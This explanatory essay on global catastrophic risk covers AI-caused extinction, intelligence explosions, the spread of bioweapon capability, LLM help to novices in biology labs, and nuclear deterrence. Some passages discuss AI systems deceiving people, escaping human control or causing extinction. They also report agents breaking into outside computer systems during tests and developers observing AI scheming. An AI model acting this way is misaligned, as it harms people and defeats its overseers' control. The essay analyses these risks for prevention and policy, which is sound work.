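Vermeer's team at RAND concluded from these cases that an AI system would need all four of these to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to keep running without human maintenance, and the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough. The team thought it plausible that someone could build such a system, perhaps without meaning to.

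Combining methods would make extinction easier. A disease would not have to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. A small remaining population would also be more likely to die out in a later natural disaster. The report still concluded that extinction by these methods was implausible unless someone intended it, and very difficult even then. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its likely benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He favours cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for pandemics and funding AI safety research.

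### Would a more capable system need RAND's methods?

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies these dangers, replied with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It saw no reason why a system much cleverer than RAND's researchers would keep to the three methods they had thought of. It also argued that RAND had used the wrong test, because a system that first gained control over people could kill them later by any means and at any speed.

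The Observatory's example is the Netherlands in 1940. German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or one in every 7,800 of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered. The occupation that followed supports the point about control, since the occupiers and their helpers murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. It ended only because foreign armies defeated Germany, and a world controlled by AI would have none to rescue it.

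But Germany already had an army in the country when the bombs fell. An AI system would need its own way of making people obey, so RAND's condition about physical power applies here too. Robots are one possibility, and a separate RAND paper warns that a software update could be enough to make millions of them serve a hostile AI. The Observatory adds that a system could steal money and hire people, or manipulate their beliefs.

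One reader of the reply asked for an example of a method that RAND had missed, since even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools. Without an example, nobody can check what the method would require, how long it would take or how people might stop it. No evidence could count against the claim that "it will think of something."

That answer is fair, but a superintelligence could still have a method that people can't foresee. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without predicting any of the moves. The beginner's confidence rests on thousands of earlier games, though, and humanity has never faced a superintelligence. Chess players also start with equal pieces, whereas people would start a conflict with a superintelligence in control of nearly all the resources, including the power stations.

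RAND's first condition, that an AI system must aim at extinction, is harder to defend. It may hold for the three methods in the report, but people have wiped out many animals without meaning to. Sailors did not intend to exterminate Christmas Island's native rats, which died out after ships brought infected rats to the island. The indifferent AI system in ÓhÉigeartaigh's example would also kill people as a side effect.

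### What happened in 2026

Recent progress in AI has made one argument for doubting its existential risk much weaker. In 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* could still point to disappointing new models, but by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting that AI completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. In September OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

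GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from September 2026, warns of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to the paper, only thousands of people now work on the most advanced systems, and copies of an automated researcher could add the equivalent of millions. People might then have little or no oversight of the research, and superintelligent systems could permanently escape human control.

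Whether progress would speed up depends on whether research gets faster more quickly than the problems get harder. Suppose each doubling of AI ability makes research s times as fast, while the next doubling takes r times as much work. Each doubling then takes r/s times as long as the one before. If s is 2, r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 9 months and just under 7. Ten doublings take less than four years, compared with ten years at a steady pace. But if r is 3, the first three doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and there is no explosion.

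Nobody knows the true values. According to the paper's summary, preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome such obstacles. But the authors also accept that limited computer hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, citing Axios.

Tasks that are hard to automate limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would finish 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 per cent, it would finish ten times as fast. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent therefore does not show that research is about to become many times faster, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest. The calculation ignores extra projects that copies of the AI could take on.

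The companies' figures are also hard to check. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Nearly all of that evidence depends on what companies choose to publish.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. These incidents weaken the argument that agents will stay within the limits their developers intend. They do not show that any system wants power for its own sake, could resist a determined effort to shut it down, or could kill large numbers of people.

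### Why sceptics want evidence for every link

Some critics object to discussing extinction from AI because they think it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as misinformation and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence for some critics' claim that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. The popularity of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The objection about attention concerns which problems people should work on first, and the danger of extinction could be real even if people have been neglecting other problems.

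Noema argues that extinction by a rogue AI depends on doubtful assumptions about how intelligence, technology and society will develop, and that the system would have to overcome many physical limits. It adds that researchers would have several chances to intervene, for example by finding a fault in testing or refusing to connect a model to dangerous equipment.

An outcome that requires many conditions can be very unlikely even when no single condition is. To use invented numbers, if RAND's four conditions were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of being met, the chance of all four being met would be 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A vivid story that depends on several conditions can therefore feel more probable than it is.

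But the conditions are probably not independent. A system clever enough to deceive people for years might also be able to take over physical systems and arrange its own maintenance. If a single advance with a 10 per cent chance of happening supplied all three abilities, and the chance of the harmful aim were also 10 per cent, the total would be 1 in 100, a hundred times higher than if the conditions were independent. More than one route to disaster would raise it further. Multiplying separate guesses can therefore be as misleading as a good story, though it would understate the danger rather than exaggerate it.

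The evidence for RAND's conditions is uneven. Vermeer notes that developers have already observed AI capable of scheming and deception, which is relevant to whether a system could mislead people. How much control AI has over physical systems will depend partly on what companies and governments connect to it. No one has shown that a system aims to cause extinction, though extinction as a side effect would not require that aim. The ability to survive without people looks furthest away, because machines would have to repair power lines, replace worn-out chips, and run the mines and factories that supply both.

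## How many people could cause a global catastrophe

Even an AI system that still depends on people for its electricity could add to the danger by teaching more of them how to do great harm. The chance of a catastrophe depends on how many people could start one as well as on how powerful their weapons are. Thousands of individuals who could each kill a billion people might be a greater danger than nine governments that could do the same, even if each individual was far less likely than a government to try.

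### The arithmetic of many actors

Let n be the number of people, groups or governments able to cause a catastrophe, and let p be the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that at least one does so has the same form as the formula for risk over many years, with actors in place of years:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If nine actors, the current number of nuclear states, each had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 0.9 per cent a year. With ten thousand actors at 0.001 per cent each, it would be about 9.5 per cent, more than ten times as high, even though each actor would be a hundred times less likely to cause one. Over ten years, the chances would be about 9 per cent and 63 per cent.

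If n people could each cause a global catastrophe, and each has a probability p of doing so, the total probability is close to n × p when it is small. Halving the number of people who could cause a catastrophe therefore helps about as much as making each of them half as likely to do it.

The formula assumes that actors behave independently, which governments do not. If all nine would act in the same world crisis and at no other time, and that crisis had a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, the yearly chance that at least one acts would be 0.1 per cent instead of 0.9. If p is right, links between actors can't push that chance above n × p, which is 0.9 per cent for the nine and 10 per cent for the ten thousand.

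But p may rise after a first attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom expects that one attack with an easily made nuclear weapon would give people everywhere the idea of doing the same. The survivors of one disaster might then face several more.

Actors also differ in how likely they are to attack. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, points out that somebody might learn the necessary skills solely to end civilisation. Suppose that one person in a group of 10,000 is certain to attack this year and the rest never would. The average chance per person is 0.01 per cent, from which the formula gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one attack, but the true chance is 100 per cent.

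### Joy's warning and Rees's bet

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this worry to a wide audience in 2000 with an essay in *Wired* magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". His main concern was that advances in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could produce technology that copies itself. The Register (2000) reported that he thought these fields more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction because they would not need such massive resources.

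Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" (quoted in Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*). He wanted scientists to discuss it early, and he thought the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, had started about 15 years too late, in 1957. Nobody has built the self-copying nanomachines that Joy feared, but microbes already copy themselves, and later versions of the argument used biology as their main example.

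The astronomer Martin Rees made a similar case in his book *Our Final Century* (2003). He also offered a public bet that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, with the six months beginning by the end of 2020 at the latest. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. Rees expected thousands or even millions of people to have the necessary skills by then, and he worried about loners with the mindset of people who write computer viruses. He doubted that any government could enforce rules against them better than it enforces drug laws.

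The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, for 400 dollars. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), their joint article, sets out their disagreement. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a germ. Complex plots also tend to fail through mishaps, incompetence, defectors or police surveillance. Rees replied that even one success would be too many if the damage spread around the world.

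Some invented numbers show how the two positions differ. If one person in a million wanted to kill as many people as possible, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. If one person in 10,000 had the skills, and skilled people were as likely as anyone else to want to kill, the expected number of people with both the desire and the skills would be 0.8. Pinker would then be right to find the danger small. But if new tools made the skills ten times as common, the expected number would rise to eight, even if no one became more violent. Skilled people are not always harmless. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

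COVID-19 killed far more than a million people, but the bet excluded natural pandemics. When the bet fell due in January 2021, Rees and Pinker agreed to wait, because they could not rule out that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two of 11 named public health agencies had called a leak more likely than not by the end of 2024. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, that they took the criterion and the deadline from Metaculus, a forecasting website.

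Weeks before the deadline, none of the 11 agencies had endorsed the leak theory, so Pinker was on course to win. But he told Ridley he would put the chance of a leak at 60 per cent. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 scientists who had advised the World Health Organization report a June 2025 assessment that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

The bet is therefore poor evidence for either man's view of the future. Proof of a leak would have shown that accidents can make up a large part of p, but it would not have confirmed Rees's fear of loners, because the Wuhan laboratory was a state institute staffed by trained virologists.

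### Sotos's model of how long a civilisation lasts

Sotos, a physician, used the many-actors formula to ask how long a technological civilisation is likely to survive. He called the number of capable actors E and the yearly chance that each one acts P. In his model the first attack always ends civilisation, by which he means that it can no longer communicate across interstellar space. Some people could still be alive. The time by which civilisation has an even chance of having ended is roughly:

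0.7 / (E × P)

Sotos put the present value of E, the number of people who could end civilisation, at about two (the leaders of the United States and Russia). To see how far it might rise, he searched a database of medical research for papers on genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. The papers listed about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on at least five papers. If someone discovered a genetic method of ending civilisation, many of these people might be able to use it.

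| Capable actors | Yearly chance that each one acts | Time to a 50 per cent risk | Time to a 1 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2,850 | 990 years | 14 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 690 years | 10 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 7 months |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 690 years | 10 years |

The third row applies the formula to all the frequent authors. The last row uses a future imagined by Sotos, in which hospitals employ a million people to write genetic programs into viruses that treat cancer. Each of these people would have to be extraordinarily unlikely to cause a catastrophe to keep the total risk down to 1 per cent in ten years.

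The results depend heavily on P, which nobody has measured. If P were one in a billion for each of the 180,000 authors instead of one in 10 million, the 39 years would become about 3,900. Sotos also accepts that far fewer than 180,000 people engineer organisms, and that some authors publish under more than one name. His model is more useful for estimating how reliable people would have to be than for predicting when civilisation might end.

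### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because a technology cannot be uninvented.

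Bostrom gives an example by changing one fact of history. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A real bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery would have been enough.

Nick Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could have tried to keep the method secret, but other physicists would have discovered it too. A government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked out the answer. Confiscating all the world's glass, metal and batteries would have been hopeless. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed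 many cities. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become much better at preventing crimes and at governing the world together. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but does not claim that it is true.

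Bostrom explains that the danger depends on both how powerful a weapon is and how easy it is to make. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that would kill billions from a single release, one successful team would be enough to cause a global catastrophe, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

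### What keeps the number of actors down

The main barrier to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people and spent most of its money on plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. Bostrom knows of no group outside government that has ever had a nuclear weapon. A group could steal the material instead of producing it, but because it is a physical substance, guards can protect it and inspectors can keep count of it.

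Biological weapons have no equivalent bottleneck. Microbes multiply by themselves, and the equipment for growing them has many peaceful uses. According to Rees, hundreds of laboratories study or modify dangerous pathogens.

Skill is a more important barrier. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and from colleagues and cannot easily write it down. Even well-funded government programmes struggled when teams had to reproduce each other's work or when secrecy kept specialists apart.

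Aum Shinrikyo's failures support her argument. The cult had thousands of members, a lot of money and some trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried to make botulinum toxin, a powerful poison, and sprayed what it made in and around Tokyo without any known victims. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a Tokyo building. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The bacteria were a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The cult did make the nerve gas sarin, and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

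The case is less reassuring about motives, because a rich, organised group wanted to kill huge numbers of people but lacked the competence. Another group might make fewer mistakes or have better advice.

Only a few companies can train a leading AI model, because training takes huge numbers of specialised chips and at least hundreds of millions of dollars. But anyone who obtains the trained model's files can run copies on far less equipment. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and these have tended to trail the best private models by months. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, and users can remove many of its safeguards.

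The number of people who could cause a catastrophe with AI depends on the kind of catastrophe. Only a handful of organisations could be the first to build a superintelligence that escapes control, so the number for that danger is small, perhaps as small as it is for nuclear war. The number who could cause a biological catastrophe with the help of an AI tutor could be enormous, if the tutor is good enough.

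### A laboratory trial of AI's help

Swoboda and colleagues describe how AI could give attackers expert knowledge, but that knowledge is useful only to those who can apply it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, score well in written biology tests. But someone who gets a correct answer from a chatbot might still be unable to do the work by hand.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do biology laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned participants to two groups: 76 people could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from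 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The participants had five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged the results.

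Three of the tasks, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, made up the core sequence. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is too small to suggest that AI made people less likely to succeed.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group finished about six days earlier on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Across all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

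When novices tried to assemble DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and suggested the wrong materials, and the novices could not always spot the errors. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better for teaching techniques that depend on seeing and handling things.

These results only partly support the idea that tacit knowledge is a strong barrier. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher. But about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the whole sequence.

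The trial was also too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence. It also did not test setting up a laboratory, obtaining materials or joining the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do.

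The models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as the worst case. Errors in analysing genetic sequences held participants back, and the researchers note that newer specialised systems make far fewer of them. People may also become better at using AI.

Developers had already taken precautions with some of the models in the trial. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar step with GPT-5 that August. These decisions are consistent with the trial, because such precautions don't require proof that a novice has succeeded, and the trial's plausible range, which reached 2.62, doesn't rule out the danger.

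Even modest help from AI could matter if many people received it. If AI increased the number of capable actors in the earlier example from 10,000 to 14,000, the yearly risk would rise from 9.5 to about 13 per cent. If it multiplied their number by 2.62, the risk would be about 23 per cent. These figures only illustrate the scale, because succeeding at one laboratory task is very different from being able to cause a catastrophe.

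### Whether destructive power is really spreading

Rees cites progress in biology as evidence that dangerous abilities are spreading. The project that produced the first draft of the human genome had a budget of three billion dollars, and by 2021 reading a person's genome cost less than a thousand. In 2011 two research groups altered the H5N1 influenza virus so that it could spread more easily. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had made the extinct horsepox virus from scratch, which implied that somebody could also make smallpox. But experts did all of this work, and being able to read DNA cheaply does not enable someone to build a working virus.

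The economist Robin Hanson is not convinced that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's argument, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than one could 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

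The history of bioterrorism fits Hanson's view. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated restaurant salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, sickening 751 people but killing none. The anthrax letters killed five. A leak from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 killed at least 66 people, more than both attacks together.

How reassuring this record is depends on how long the ability has existed. If 10,000 people had been able to cause a catastrophe since 2001, each with a 0.001 per cent chance a year, there would have been only about an 8 per cent chance of 25 years without one. The quiet record is fairly strong evidence against that combination. It is much weaker evidence against the third row of Sotos's table, which would give a 64 per cent chance of 25 quiet years. And if the ability is only now becoming common, the past says little about it. (If COVID-19 did come from a laboratory,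 the record was not quiet at all.)

Better and more widespread defences would reduce E even if nobody forgot how to make the weapon, because in Sotos's model a person counts as capable only if their weapon would get past the defences. Sotos doubts that defenders can keep up. Attackers could choose from many agents, and defenders would have to detect each new one, develop a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and persuade governments to use them in time.

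His objection applies best to vaccines and drugs made for a particular germ. Masks and filtered air work against many airborne germs, including unidentified ones. Defenders also have far more money and people than a terrorist group, and they can work openly. But they need the equipment in place before an outbreak, which costs money even in years without one.

Governments could also limit access. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine to make it. If a weapon became so easy to make that none of this worked, he thinks full protection would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. That could give a government the means to rule permanently, which might itself be an existential catastrophe.

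The case for the milder measures does not depend on the vulnerable world hypothesis being true. They would reduce n with modest drawbacks, and reducing n matters most if threats of punishment can't reduce p.

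## How mutual assured destruction works and how it can fail

Fear of retaliation is the main restraint on the nine governments that could start a nuclear war. The American strategist Bernard Brodie set out the idea in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), a year after the first atomic bombs. He argued that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to prevent wars rather than win them. A country would first have to make sure it could strike back after a surprise attack, because an enemy that expected no retaliation would have little reason not to attack.

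### What the standoff requires

Being able to destroy each other is not enough. As Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, explain, each side must also recognise that both could do unacceptable damage in retaliation. For the standoff to keep the peace, at least five conditions have to be met:

1. Each side knows who its opponents are and could tell which of them had attacked.
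2. The leaders on both sides value survival more than anything they could win by attacking.
3. Enough weapons would survive a first strike to devastate the attacker.
4. The attacker believes that somebody would really order the retaliation.
5. Warning systems are reliable, and leaders can communicate with their own forces and with the enemy.

Missiles make the first condition fairly easy to meet, because satellites can see a launch and radar can trace its path. The third condition is harder to meet. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation disputed the common belief that owning bombs was enough to deter an enemy. A bomber could retaliate only if it survived the attack, received its orders, reached enemy territory, got past the defences and destroyed a target that might have shelters. If each bomber had an 80 per cent chance of completing each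 of these five steps, only about a third of the force would succeed.

What counts as unacceptable damage is a matter of judgement. In 1964 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said killing about a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would end the country as a national society. He thought this would take about 400 weapons. Three years later the United States had more than 31,000. Mian and Pelopidas trace part of the excess to "damage limitation", the aim of destroying enemy weapons before the enemy could fire them. Planners assumed they might need more than one warhead to destroy each enemy missile, so each side's arsenal gave the other a reason to build more. A force that can limit damage this way also threatens the enemy's ability to retaliate, which the standoff depends on.

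### Threatening a risk instead of a war

Destroying an attacker's cities would not bring back a country's own, so the attacker might doubt that the country would retaliate. A threat to start an all-out war over a small dispute is even harder to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling offered an answer he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government cannot convincingly threaten to deliberately start a war that would destroy it, but it can raise the risk of a war nobody chooses, for example by sending warships to block a rival's fleet.

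Suppose that a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100 for each of two countries, on a scale where a disputed island is worth 3 to one of them and 1 to the other. Neither would start a war for the island. But if sending in warships carries a 2 per cent chance of war, the expected loss to each side is 2. The country that values the island at 3 can accept that risk, and the other is better off giving way. If each thinks the other will give way, they may keep escalating, and ten moves with a 2 per cent risk each would together carry about an 18 per cent chance of war.

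The Watson Institute's *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) describes research by Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott on how chance can give a leader leverage in a nuclear crisis, even though someone must still decide to escalate. Part of the explanation is that anger and humiliation make people less predictable, so even a leader who wants to avoid war cannot be sure what an opponent or a subordinate will do.

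### When a first strike would pay

A simple formula shows why secure forces discourage attack. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives it to contrast nuclear deterrence with the race for advanced AI. Let s be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy completely, V the value of doing so, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I the cost of attacking. The expected result of an attack is:

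sV − (1 − s)D − I

Tan assumes that waiting preserves the peace and is worth zero. An attack therefore pays only if V is greater than the value that makes this expression zero:

V* = (I + (1 − s)D) / s

With I = 1, the threshold varies as follows:

| Chance of disarming the enemy (s) | V* if retaliation costs 100 | V* if retaliation costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 23 |
| 50% | 102 | 202 |
| 10% | 910 | 1,810 |
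| 1% | 10,000 | 19,900 |

If retaliation would do 100 units of damage and a first strike has an even chance of success, victory must be worth just over 100 units to justify the strike. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, victory must be worth just over 900, and few political aims are worth nine times the damage of a nuclear war. Doubling the damage from retaliation only about doubles the value victory must have. A country can therefore gain more safety by hiding some of its weapons than by adding warheads where the enemy can find them.

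Having more weapons still makes an arsenal harder to destroy if they are kept in separate places. If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it would have only a 12 per cent chance of destroying all 20. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks are harder to find than silos, which is why the larger nuclear powers have spent heavily on them.

The weak point is the assumption that waiting is safe. In a crisis, a leader may think the enemy is about to strike. If waiting carries an expected loss of W, the threshold falls to (I + (1 − s)D − W) / s. If the leader sees an even chance of an attack that would cause a loss of 100, W is 50. With s at 50 per cent, the threshold then drops from 102 to 2, and almost any prize would justify striking first. With s at 10 per cent, the threshold is still 410. Schelling called this danger the reciprocal fear of surprise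 attack, because each side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid.

### Accidents, false alarms and bad decisions

The formula describes a leader who knows the odds and chooses calmly. A war could also start because of a technical fault, a mistaken warning, a misunderstanding or an irrational order.

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state does something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts deliberately without realising that it is crossing the enemy's red line. Accidental escalation nearly happened on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. A guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped the planes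 on the runway.

Two days later, American ships dropped explosive charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Nautilus' *Why Hasn't the World Been Destroyed in a Nuclear War Yet?*, two of the three senior officers on board thought a full attack had begun and wanted to fire the torpedo at an aircraft carrier. The third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Participants' later accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing. Still, the men on board had little contact with Moscow and could have mistaken the American signal for the start of a war.

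On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning satellite signalled a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve many more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. The satellite's sensors had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

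On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would use to authorise a nuclear response. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin was near a decision to retaliate, since relations with the United States were good.

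Petrov's caution made statistical sense. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 10,000, and a satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 9 per cent. If an equally reliable and independent radar system shows nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if a crisis has raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 100, the satellite alarm alone means a 91 per cent chance of a real attack. A false alarm is therefore much more dangerous during a crisis.

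Leaders have only minutes to do this reasoning, and they may do it badly. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that many new nuclear powers have personal dictatorships, in which few institutions can restrain a leader's impulses. She lists four common biases:

- overconfidence
- the planning fallacy, or expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do
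- the illusion of validity, or trusting a judgement because the evidence seems to form a neat story
- the prominence effect, or letting one striking consideration outweigh everything else

Democracies are not free of the problem. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

### Estimates of the yearly chance

There has never been a nuclear war between nuclear states, so researchers cannot estimate the risk by counting past cases. Some instead estimate the probability of each step that could lead to one, as the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman did in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in 50 years that could have led to a major crisis, or 6 per cent a year, and assumed that a third of such events would produce a crisis like the one over Cuba, which gives 2 per cent a year. He put the chance that such a crisis would lead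 to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and used the same range for the chance that this would grow into full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.02 to 0.5 per cent chance of full-scale war each year. Only the count of three events comes from the historical record, and people can disagree about that too.

Other estimates come from surveys of experts. In 2005 the office of the US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of about 80 security specialists, whose median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 2008 Oxford survey, which also asked about engineered pandemics, gave a median estimate of a 30 per cent chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people by 2100. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely a nuclear catastrophe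 was to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) said 1 per cent. The last column of the table below spreads each probability evenly over the years it covers.

| Estimate | Event | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a Cuba-like crisis | 0.02 to 0.5% |
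| Lugar survey | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| Oxford survey | Wars killing at least 1 million | 0.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

The highest figure is about 100 times the lowest, partly because the estimates cover different events. A terrorist bomb in one city would count in Lugar's survey but in none of the others. But experts and superforecasters answered the same question, and their estimates still differed fivefold. Over a century, a risk of 0.05 per cent a year adds up to about 5 per cent, and a risk of 0.5 per cent a year adds up to about 39 per cent.

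### Deterrence or luck

The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan set out the best-known disagreement about this record in their book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make the consequences of a mistake so obvious that even reckless leaders become careful. Leaders in 1914 could hope for a quick victory, but no leader can hope to gain much from a war that destroys their own capital. He thought a small arsenal was enough for this, and that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful.

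Sagan replied that armed forces, not perfectly rational states, look after the weapons. Large organisations follow routines, compete with one another and hide their errors. They may also fail to protect weapons from a first strike unless civilians press them to. Sagan had studied the Volk Field alarm and other incidents, and argued that safety measures can create new ways for a complicated system to fail, as happened when the Duluth guard used an alarm system meant to protect the base.

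Some strong evidence supports Waltz. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies for four decades and never fought a major war directly. Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and write that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. But deterrence has not stopped all fighting between nuclear states. Soviet and Chinese troops killed each other on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought a limited war in 1999.

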